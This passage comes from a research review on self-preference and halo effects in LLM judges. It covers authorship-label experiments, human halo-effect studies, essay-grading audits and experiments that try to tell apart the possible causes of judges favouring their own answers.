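In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of sets for each judge that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind round. The judge had chosen one set in each pair, and another model had chosen the other. Their average scores had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and their scores in each category within 1 point. The judge then scored each set separately under two labels, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", with three repetitions.

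| Who actually chose the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The actual source made practically no difference on its own, because the paired sets were matched and the judges had already scored them about equally. The label had just as much effect when it was false. If the judges had detected the true source, one might expect a false label to have less effect.

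Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with the blind scores for the same sets. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the shift was a penalty for other models' work. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own and barely changed the rest, while GPT-5.5's only change was to lower its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

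Part of the penalty might apply to machine authorship in general. The label "another language model" identifies the author as both someone else and a language model, while "your own selection" has no reference to a language model. According to Chae and colleagues, earlier work by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave more credit to text labelled as a human's than as an LLM's. Testing a third label, such as "someone else's selection", would show how much of the penalty is due to machine authorship.

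The "own" label also stated that the judge had chosen these constraints as the most useful for a story. Its judgment may reflect consistency with that earlier decision, which isn't quite the same as favoring its own work.

To test whether the effect extends to full texts, Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it didn't simply make the judges more generous. It had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. The overall shift was about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story constraints.

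Together, these experiments are good evidence for the third link, that telling a judge it produced an output can raise the score it gives that output. But the effect may not be the same when the judge infers this on its own, perhaps with little confidence.

### When the label is a model's name

Labels with real model names are harder to interpret because a name also carries a reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf and colleagues, 2025), discussed by Chae and colleagues, three commercial models judged blog posts with no label, the true author's name or a false one. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude appeared to favor itself and Gemini to mark itself down.

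An effect of self-attribution would require each judge to give its own name more credit than the other judges give it. Suppose Claude and Gemini, acting as judges, both give a post 8 when it carries Claude's name and 6 when it carries Gemini's. Claude scores the post two points higher under its own name, but Gemini also scores it two points higher under Claude's name. The difference of differences is (8 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 0, so Claude's higher score for its own name isn't necessarily self-preference.

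Reputation could plausibly explain these results, since Bai and colleagues found that models associate good writing with GPT and Claude. A model may also not recognize its own name. GLM-4.5, for example, sometimes called itself Claude, so it might take an answer labeled "Claude" as its own but not one labeled "GLM".

Panickssery and colleagues also used named labels. They named the source after each summary in a pair, either correctly or with the two names swapped, and measured how much the model preferred the summary it had actually written.

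| Judge | XSUM, no labels | XSUM, correct | XSUM, swapped | CNN/DailyMail, correct | CNN/DailyMail, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the names reversed GPT-4's preference and shifted GPT-3.5's in the same direction. On CNN/DailyMail, the effect was small. Llama 2 preferred its own summaries much more with labels than without. Correct and incorrect labels had the same effect, so a belief about which summary was its own can't have caused the change.

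GPT-4 may have recognized its own XSUM summaries without labels. Correct names hardly changed its preference, while swapped names lowered it by 0.39, as expected if GPT-4 had already attributed the summaries to itself and a correct label added no information. But its recognition score on XSUM was only 0.67, so correct names should still have helped in many pairs, and the pattern doesn't appear on CNN/DailyMail. Reputation could also explain the drop, since the swapped labels put GPT-4's name on a summary by a weaker model or a person.

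### Showing all three links in one task

The evidence for the three links comes from different models, texts and questions, so it doesn't establish that any one judge does all three when grading an ordinary answer.

A convincing test of whether self-recognition raises a judge's scores for its own answers would use unlabeled answers from the judge and other LLMs of similar ability, with an independent measure of each answer's quality. The judge would grade the answers in one session and identify its own in another. Its identifications would have to be better than chance even on pairs where it had preferred the other model's answer. The researchers would then repeat the grading while suppressing the judge's ability to recognize its own answers. If this lowered its scores for those answers, but didn't change its scores for equally good answers by other models or reduce its overall accuracy,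 the test would show that the judge recognizes its own answers while grading and scores them higher as a result.

The existing figures also allow a rough estimate of such an effect. Suppose that, while grading, a judge attributes to itself 60% of its own answers and 40% of other models' answers. Its own answers receive the benefit of self-attribution 20 percentage points more often. If that benefit is 0.43 points, as with the labels on the story constraints, the score shift is 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. With the smaller label effect from the research proposals, it would be 0.04 points on a ten-point scale. The shift could be larger if judges give their own unprompted attributions more weight than a label, but nobody has measured that.

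## The human halo effect and how far it applies to LLM judges

LLM judges gave higher scores on every criterion when a label told them they had chosen a set of story ingredients themselves. Psychologists have studied a similar spillover in human raters for a century. They call it the halo effect, in which a general impression or a single attribute influences ratings of other attributes. Researchers now use the term for LLM judges too, sometimes as if it explained why a judge favors certain models. Whether it can explain this depends on what causes the halo effect in people, and on whether the effect could make a score depend on which judge is scoring which model's work.

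### Thorndike and the cold instructor

Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, started with ratings of employees at two large industrial corporations. Ratings of the same man for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very highly and very evenly correlated. Both the strength and the evenness of the correlations are suspicious. If raters had judged each trait separately, one would expect intelligence to correlate more closely with technical skill than with reliability. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling influenced all their ratings.

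Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that correlations between ratings of different traits can't prove a halo effect. People with pleasant personalities may really be better-looking on average. A rater's tastes can also produce correlations. They imagine a football player who likes hearty manners and brawny looks, and a drama student who likes wit and lean looks. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will be correlated, even though neither rating influenced the other.

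They therefore ran an experiment in which a Belgian psychology instructor with a pronounced accent recorded two seven-minute interviews, acting warm and respectful towards students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students watched one interview. Their liking for him, on an eight-point scale, averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and very few of the second.

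The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions without sound to another 34 students. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. A real difference in appearance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the silent videos couldn't test for a difference in his accent, which he may have softened when he was being warm.

The students didn't notice the effect. Most of those asked said that their liking for the instructor hadn't influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Raters can therefore be wrong about why they gave a score, which is a reason to be cautious about the reasoning an LLM judge prints before its verdict.

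Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish weak halo from strong halo. In the weak version, raters use a general impression to guess at something they can't observe. In the strong version, the impression changes their judgment of something they can observe. Both could occur in LLM judges. A judge that scores a clear answer as unclear because it rates the conclusion poorly would show strong halo. A judge that can't check a medical claim and gives it credit because the answer looks professional would be closer to the weak version.

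### Explanations of human halo

Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, traces the halo effect to several causes. Raters often see only a small part of a person's behavior. They forget details and fill the gaps with their beliefs about which traits go together. Vague criteria and raters' lack of motivation or knowledge make this worse.

Later work reduced the possibilities to three causal models, which *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) credits to Fisicaro and Lance. Suppose a rater grades a medical answer on accuracy, completeness and tone. In the general-impression model, the rater forms an overall opinion of the answer, which affects all three scores. In the salient-dimension model, one striking feature, such as a reassuring tone, raises the scores for accuracy and completeness. In the inadequate-discrimination model, the rater doesn't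 properly distinguish accuracy from completeness and scores much the same thing twice.

*Tests of three causal models of halo rater error* (Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro, 1994) found the general-impression model the most defensible of the three. *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) then examined whether some rating conditions could favor one model over another. The general-impression model was still the prevailing account when *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) tested a prediction from it.

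### True and illusory halo

Some of the correlation between scores on different criteria is real. Students with a large vocabulary tend to write better-organized essays, so an accurate rater's scores for vocabulary and organization will correlate. Psychologists call this true halo, and they call any correlation added by the rater's errors illusory halo.

One way to separate them is to give each criterion to a different rater, so that nobody's opinion of the vocabulary can affect their score for organization. If the two scores correlate at 0.7 when one rater gives both and at 0.5 when different raters give them, the extra 0.2 is probably illusory. Eckes and Jin warn that some illusory halo can remain, because the same feature, such as neat handwriting, may impress all the raters.

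Eckes and Jin tried a statistical method that needs no special design to find raters who treat all the criteria as equally difficult. If essays generally score lower on grammar than on content, a rater who gives nearly equal scores for both may be grading an overall impression. The method flagged three of twelve raters in one of two German-language writing assessments, but a model that allowed for such raters fitted the data no better than a simpler one that didn't.

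Halo scores are hard to interpret even for human raters. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, viewers rated videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the behaviors were actually correlated, and only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between their ratings. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a rater's halo errors were very unstable when the behavior being rated changed, with an average stability coefficient of 0.20. A 1993 review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

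Research on LLM judges has used the halo effect to describe at least three findings: scores for different criteria rise and fall together, judges give higher scores to work by prestigious authors, and presentation affects judgments of correctness. A study that finds one of these effects hasn't shown that the others occur.

### Severity in a large essay audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint, is the most thorough comparison of LLM judges with human raters. Its hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed in advance, though the evidence for this is the author's own records, because the public copy of the plan dates from after data collection. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored on five criteria worth 200 points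 each. The other 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP collection, each already scored by two trained people. One judge became unavailable before the English round.

Before testing for halo, the audit measured severity. The table shows how far some of the judges' average scores were from the human averages, as a percentage of the scale.

| Judge | Offset, Portuguese essays | Offset, English essays | Correlation with human scores, Portuguese |
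|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 | −19.1 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 | 0.52 |
| Nova Lite | −14.8 | −21.9 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 | 0.53 |

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge and the harshest were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. Their scores correlated nearly equally with the human scores, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. On the English essays, the two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%, depending on the essay set. The largest gap among eleven judges will naturally exceed the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two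 people's.

A model's severity also varies with the essays and the wording of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays, by 133 points out of 1,000, but slightly more lenient on the English ones. Rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably.

A judge's severity cancels in the difference of differences from the first section, but only if it stays constant. If a provider updates the judge after it grades author A and before it grades author B, the change in severity will look like a preference for one of them.

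Severity that varies with quality causes the same problem. Suppose author A's answers are better than author B's. Judge A uses the whole scale and gives them 9 and 5, while judge B avoids high scores and gives them 7 and 5. The difference of differences is (9 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 2, even though neither judge favors anyone. In the audit, judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Some of this gap must come from errors in the human scores, because people overrated some of the essays they scored very highly. To check, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained person's scores and measured the judges' offset from the other's. The judges' scores were clearly compressed toward the middle in two of the four essay sets, but not in the third, and the pattern was reversed in the fourth.

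Students wrote all these essays, so no judge could favor its own work or a related model's. Disagreement between judges about particular essays still accounted for 14.3% of the variation in scores, almost as much as differences in severity (16.7%). Judges will therefore disagree about individual texts even when none of them is related to the author. Evidence of self-preference has to show that the disagreement consistently favors the judge's own answers across many questions.

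### Do judges show more halo than people?

To measure halo, Sunkavalli first predicted every score from the essay, the criterion and the judge. Leaving out a term for repeated runs, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_d-\alpha_j-\tau_k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the overall quality of essay $n$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of criterion $d$, $\alpha_j$ the severity of judge $j$ (here higher means harsher) and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching score $k$ rather than the one below. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge's residuals for different criteria are correlated, an essay that it scores unexpectedly high for grammar also tends to score unexpectedly high for argument. The average of these correlations is the halo measure.

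The LLM judges averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, and the trained people averaged 0.148 on two of the English essay sets. The difference was just over the 0.10 margin set in advance, which suggested that LLM judges show more halo than people do.

But the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the people and computed all the residuals together, the result reversed. In one set, the median judge's halo score was 0.19, and the two people's were 0.36 and 0.47. In the other, the median judge's was 0.37, and the people's were 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person in either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that the check might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way.

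The joint analysis may also overstate the human raters' halo. Their halo figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the analysis included only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores, although the human ratings hadn't changed. This is probably because the estimate of each essay's quality, $\theta_n$, combines scores from eleven judges and only two people, so it mostly reflects the judges' opinion. If the judges think an essay deserves a 3 on every trait and a person thinks it deserves a 5, the person's residuals are about +2 on every trait, which counts as halo even if the person is right. But an impression that all the judges share becomes part of $\theta_n$ and disappears from their residuals, so it isn't counted as halo.

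Comparing each judge with itself removes the need for a human baseline. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each criterion. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. The test was fairly small and was added to the plan later, but it suggests that about half of the correlation came from producing the five scores together.

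### Criteria that rise and fall together

Higher correlations have appeared in chatbot evaluation. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare answers to Arena-Hard requests on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict, all in one reply. The rank correlations between most criteria were above 0.93. Correlations this high are suspicious for criteria such as completeness and conciseness, which often conflict. Some of the correlation is probably true halo, because a strong model tends to beat a weak one on most criteria, but there were no human ratings to show how much. Scoring each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the models.

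The same judges' results are also a reason to doubt the general-impression explanation. If one impression drove all five scores, it should drive the overall verdict too, so the scores should predict the verdict well. They predicted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts fairly well, leaving 26% of the variation unexplained. They left about 90% unexplained for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode, so whatever made its scores agree with each other had little connection with its verdicts.

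Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, found a much closer fit in summaries, dialogue and essays, where criterion scores accounted for 76% to 93% of the variation in overall scores. However, the judges' weights for the criteria had little in common with human weights. The rubric's structure explained about 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined the scores as the choice of model did. If halo works similarly, most of it comes from the grading prompt and affects all judges alike, so it would mostly cancel out in comparisons between judges.

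Yes-or-no criteria can affect each other too. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on HealthBench criteria when a judge sees them one at a time and when it sees up to ten together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of individual criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict counts as a mismatch for the whole conversation. If each of ten verdicts has an independent 89% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so only about 30% of the time.

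The paper argues that this isn't random variation, since repeated runs with different seeds agreed at least 98% of the time. But the judge in its evaluations normally outputs the most likely token at each step, so changing the seed would have little effect. If the repeated runs did the same, a better control would be to make a harmless change to the prompt and count how many verdicts change.

More importantly, interference isn't necessarily halo. A halo effect would make verdicts more alike when the judge sees the criteria together, with a good answer gaining on criteria it fails and a bad one losing on criteria it meets. Interference could change a verdict in either direction, and the agreement rates don't show which.

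### Prestigious authors

In Landy and Sigall's (1974) classic experiment on author effects, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, male students rated an essay much higher when they thought an attractive woman had written it than when they thought an unattractive woman had, especially if the essay was poor. Nisbett and Wilson don't consider this a halo effect in the strict sense, because the experiment varied a single attribute of the author rather than a general impression of her, and measured ratings of her work rather than her other attributes. LLM judges also grade work rather than people, so an effect of the author's reputation on their grades would be a halo effect only in this looser sense.

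Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether author affiliation affects LLM reviews, using 165 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed each paper without author names, with authors from highly ranked universities, and with authors from small, made-up institutions. In that order, Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Some papers contained planted errors, and prestige also made no difference to how many of these the models found.

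The result is clear for these two models, but they barely responded to quality either. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Given only the text, without author names, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. Scores this uniform leave little room for a prestige effect to show. The invented institutions may also have seemed unfamiliar rather than undistinguished. Alharbi notes that earlier studies of LLM reviewers did find affiliation bias. The effects of model names in the previous section also suggest that reputation can matter in other settings.

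Figures had a larger effect than affiliations. When the models could see a paper's figures, Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, although the models found fewer of the planted errors. Good figures can legitimately raise a paper's score, but this increase can't reflect much careful checking, because neither model reliably compared any planted visual error with the figure it contradicted.

### The "effort halo" in code grading

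It should be easiest to show that presentation affects judged correctness in programming, where tests can check whether code works. Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports such an effect. The company's head of product wrote it about a judge that Faros uses in the evaluations it sells. One LLM writes a checklist for each programming task, and another scores code changes against it from 0 to 1 without running them or being told which model wrote them.

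Faros AI examined the scores given to code changes that failed every test for their task. On 217 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a model that solved only 16% of the tasks averaged 0.86 on its complete failures, higher than the average for a model that solved 33%. The company attributes such differences to code that looks as if a thorough engineer wrote it.

There are other possible explanations. The two models failed different tasks, and the weaker one also failed easier ones, where it may be simpler to satisfy most of the checklist without getting the code to work. Comparing the models only on tasks that both failed would remove this difference. A checklist may also omit the requirement that the tests check, in which case the judge applied the checklist correctly and the checklist was wrong. Two code changes that fail every test can also differ in how close they are to working. Faros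 AI found that mechanical problems such as a broken import explained only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on a related benchmark, but code can be nearly right in many other ways.

Faros AI describes as its strongest test one that keeps the underlying model the same and changes the harness, the software that lets the model read and edit files. Failed changes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one harness and 0.47 with another. A harness can change how good the code is as well as how it looks, because it affects which files the model finds and whether it can test its work. The test therefore may not hold capability constant, although Faros AI says it does.

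The experiments on specific features are more convincing, and they count against calling this a halo effect, because visible signs of effort didn't raise scores. Adding or removing comments in failed code changed scores by less than 0.01, even when the comments claimed that the code was correct. Adding logging and error handling lowered scores by 0.05 in Python. Faros AI concludes that the judge responds to the overall structure of the code, but acknowledges that it reached this conclusion by elimination.

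The company found unexplained differences in scores for failed code, but it did not measure whether one attribute influenced the rating of another. The differences remained when it changed the judge model. If the new judge favored the same coding styles, the judges share a bias, like a general preference for markdown, and that bias can't explain self-preference.

### Does the human explanation transfer?

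Several causes of human halo don't apply well to LLM judges. A supervisor may rate an employee from memory after six months, while an LLM judge has the whole answer in its prompt. The judge also has no wish to finish quickly or avoid offending anyone, and if it scores grammar and argument in separate calls, it has no memory of the first score when it gives the second. It still reads the whole answer in each call, so it could form a new overall impression every time. The halo that remained in Sunkavalli's separate calls may come from these impressions, from real overlap between the criteria, or from legitimate disagreement with the other judges.

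Correlated scores can also arise in ways that have no close human equivalent. Each token in a reply depends on the earlier ones, so after "grammar: 160" the probability of "argument: 160" may rise because lists of similar scores are common in the training text. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents this, which may be why separate calls reduced halo. Training on annotators' overall preferences may also correlate scores, since those preferences don't teach a model to tell accuracy from completeness. The result would resemble inadequate discrimination in human raters, but it would come from the training data rather than from tiredness or unclear instructions.

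The best argument for keeping the concept is that its definition doesn't mention any of these causes. Nisbett and Wilson changed the instructor's manner, kept his appearance the same and measured the ratings of his appearance. A researcher can do the same with an answer by changing its tone and measuring its score for accuracy. Any change in that score would be a halo effect in the functional sense, whatever happens inside the judge. The methods also transfer well, and some work better on LLMs than on people. Sunkavalli had every judge score every essay in its panel three times for about $460, which would be impractical with people.

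LLMs may also have learned the halo effect from people. Their training text includes many reviews and school reports in which people praised everything about a product or pupil they liked. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, consider it likely that human biases enter models through human-written text and human feedback. They tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. These results show that the models behave similarly to people but don't establish why, and the tests used management decisions instead of grading.

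Even if LLM judges have exactly the human kind of halo, it doesn't explain why they favor their own answers. Stanley (1961) had already separated the covariation that halo inflates, which is within one rater and across traits, from covariation across raters. Let $I_{jc}$ be judge $j$'s general impression of author model $c$'s answers, and let $h$ be the amount by which a one-point better impression raises the average score. If all judges form the same impressions, halo contributes

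$$h\,[(I_A-I_B)-(I_A-I_B)]=0$$

to the difference of differences. If judge A is more prone to halo than judge B, the result is $(h_A-h_B)(I_A-I_B)$. This favors whichever author makes the better impression, which need not be judge A.

Halo can add to self-preference only if a judge already favors its own answers more than other judges do. Any of the four causes in the earlier sections could create that initial preference, which halo would then amplify. Suppose a judge gives its own answers one extra point for style, one of five equally weighted criteria. Without halo, the average score rises by 0.2 points. If halo also adds half a point to each of the other four criteria, the average rises by (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6 points.

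High scores on all five criteria wouldn't be enough to show a halo effect, because the judge might resemble Nisbett and Wilson's football player. It could independently favor its own layout when scoring style, its own level of detail when scoring completeness and its own conclusions when scoring accuracy. A halo effect would be the better explanation if rewriting the answers in another style, with the same claims and detail, also lowered the judge's scores for accuracy and completeness.

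## Experiments that tell the mechanisms apart

An experiment can separate two causes only if they predict different results. The table shows what each cause predicts for a judge's self-preference, meaning how much higher the judge scores its own answers than other judges score them. In the last three rows, a researcher retrains the judge with one thing changed and has it grade the original version's answers. An asterisk marks a prediction that another cause in the same row shares.

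| Change | Style matching | Reward-model inheritance | Training-data overlap | Self-recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | Falls* | Falls if the reward was for form* | Falls for copied style*, stays for shared errors | Falls* |
| Change the authorship label | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* | Follows the label |
| Replace the judge with a family member | Mostly stays* | Mostly stays* | Mostly stays* | Falls |
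| Change only the reward model | Falls if the judge's style changes* | Falls* | Stays | Falls if the judge's style changes* |
| Change only the post-training data | Falls if the judge's style changes* | Stays | Falls* | Falls if the judge's style changes* |
| Change only the base model | Mostly stays* | Stays* | Falls for errors learned in pretraining | Mostly stays* |

Paraphrasing is a popular test, but it does a poor job of telling the four causes apart because any of them could make scores fall. Style matching and self-recognition make different predictions only about authorship labels and models from the judge's own family, and both tests have confounds. Chae and colleagues showed that a label can change scores even when judges show no clear self-preference without it. A judge may also mistake text from a model in its family for its own.

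Reward-model inheritance and training-data overlap differ clearly only in the rows that require retraining.

### Length, perplexity and recognition on the same verdicts

Pombal and colleagues tested three explanations in their study of rubric grading. Twelve models answered prompts from IFEval, HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, and graded the answers. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each hidden test became a yes-or-no criterion, so running the code shows whether the judge was right.

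Their measure counts how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it. They divide the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests its own code failed and 1.9% of the tests unrelated models' code failed, a ratio of about 20. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 29.7% and 16.6%, a ratio of 1.78. GPT-5's ratio is much higher mainly because it rarely passes other models' broken code.

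Like the row contrast in the second section, this ratio compares one judge's verdicts on different authors, so it can rise because a strong model's failures are harder to spot. To check this, the researchers compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratios were still between 5.5 and 12.3. Harder tests therefore don't explain all of GPT-5's self-preference, although when two programs fail the same test, one's bug can be easier to spot than the other's.

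They then tested perplexity and recognition on the nine open-weight judges. The top row below is a plain average of those judges' published ratios. The researchers may have combined the ratios differently in the other rows.

| | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.79 |
| Answers in the lowest-perplexity quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own answers the judge recognized | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
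| Own answers the judge didn't recognize | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 among answers with equal perplexity. Pombal and colleagues conclude that perplexity is not the full explanation, because the ratio stayed above 1 on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. The LiveCodeBench result is the stronger evidence, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. On HealthBench, these nine judges showed almost no self-preference on average, so there was little to explain. On IFEval, the ratio fell to 0.94, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

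The lowest-perplexity quarter of answers is also a wide group. A judge wrote only about one in twelve of the answers it graded, and nearly all of its own fell in that quarter, where they may still be more predictable than the others. A better control would match each of the judge's failed answers with another model's failed answer of nearly the same perplexity. The existing result weakens the claim that familiarity is the whole explanation for code, but it doesn't show how much familiarity contributes. The 61% fall in Awuni and colleagues' regression doesn't show that either, because it isn't a causal share.

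Answer length had no consistent effect across the benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for all twelve judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own answers to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because bugs are harder to find in longer code. The ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench and showed no clear trend on IFEval.

### Does recognition cause the preference?

Recognition gives the sharpest split on LiveCodeBench, but judges may simply claim the code they rate highly, which includes code whose bugs they missed.

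Style matching would also predict a higher ratio for the answers a judge recognizes, because those are probably the ones most like its usual writing. The split combines nine judges, too. If GPT-oss-120B, whose overall ratio was 5.97, recognized most of its own code while less biased judges recognized little of theirs, the recognized group would have a higher ratio even if recognition had no effect within any judge.

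The existing verdicts could help distinguish these explanations. If outside judges also miss more bugs in the answers the judge recognizes as its own, those bugs are probably harder to find. If the judge is just as lenient with other models' answers that it mistakes for its own, actual authorship doesn't matter, though either a belief about authorship or a familiar style could still be the cause.

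The family results are also evidence against a preference limited to the judge's own text. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 5.97 for its own failures on LiveCodeBench and 8.95 for GPT-5's. Some of that difference may be because GPT-5's bugs are harder to spot. But Qwen 3 235B also had a higher ratio for its relatives (1.18) than for itself (0.83).

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) measured recognition and preference before and after the two-word synonym edits and paraphrases described in the section on style matching. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between claiming it as its own and preferring it was 0.63. Recognition and preference both fell after the synonym edits and rose after the paraphrases. They conclude that the synonyms reduced self-preference mainly by reducing recognition.

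Some of their additional results don't fit this explanation well. Each row below shows a judge before and after the synonym replacement.

| Judge | Recognized its own answer | Chose the correct answer over its own wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

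Mistral rarely recognized its own answers, yet it picked them about 73% of the time when they were wrong. Its recognition hardly changed after the edit, but its accuracy improved the most. If recognition were the main cause of this preference, the judges whose recognition fell the most should have improved the most. The comparison is inexact because the recognition figures cover all cases, while the accuracy figures cover only cases where the judge was wrong. Mistral's very low recognition could also come from inconsistent replies when the order of the answers changed.

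A similar mismatch appeared in programming. When another model rewrote Llama-3.3-70B's incorrect code in a different style, Llama chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct solution over its own 55% of the time, up from 23%. Its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably only about 22 cases, but a direct effect of style explains the results more easily than reduced recognition does.

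### One answer ranked by eight judges

Ansari and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing different answers. In their clinical study from the first section, all eight models ranked the same eight answers to each question without seeing names. The panel had two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers compared the rank an answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven judges:

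$$D_{jq}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j}r_{kqj}-r_{jqj}$$

Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, where 1 is best. If the outside judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2.5 positions. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its general quality cancels out.

| Condition | Questions | Average bias, in positions |
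|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 620 | 1.22 |
| No scoring criteria | 100 | 1.26 |
| Names hidden | 200 | 1.24 |
| Names shown, same questions | 200 | 1.15 |

In the main experiment, all eight judges favored their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). These figures don't reliably show which judge is most biased, because a model whose answers already rank near the top has little room to promote them. Claude Opus 5's bias was only 0.97, but that was almost as large as it could be, because the published averages imply that the other judges placed its answers at about 2.0 and it placed them at 1.04.

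Without the five scoring criteria, seven of the eight judges still clearly favored their own answers. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, whose estimated bias was 0.16 with a confidence interval that included zero. The criteria therefore probably don't create the bias by rewarding a particular style of answer. This result does little to separate the four causes, since none of them requires scoring criteria.

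Showing the models' names lowered the average bias by 0.094 positions, or about 8%. Ansari and colleagues argue that this makes style, formatting or ways of reasoning more likely explanations than explicit self-identification. The result weakens the idea that judges favor their own names. If judges had recognized only some of their own answers and ranked those higher, showing the correct names should have increased the bias by identifying the rest.

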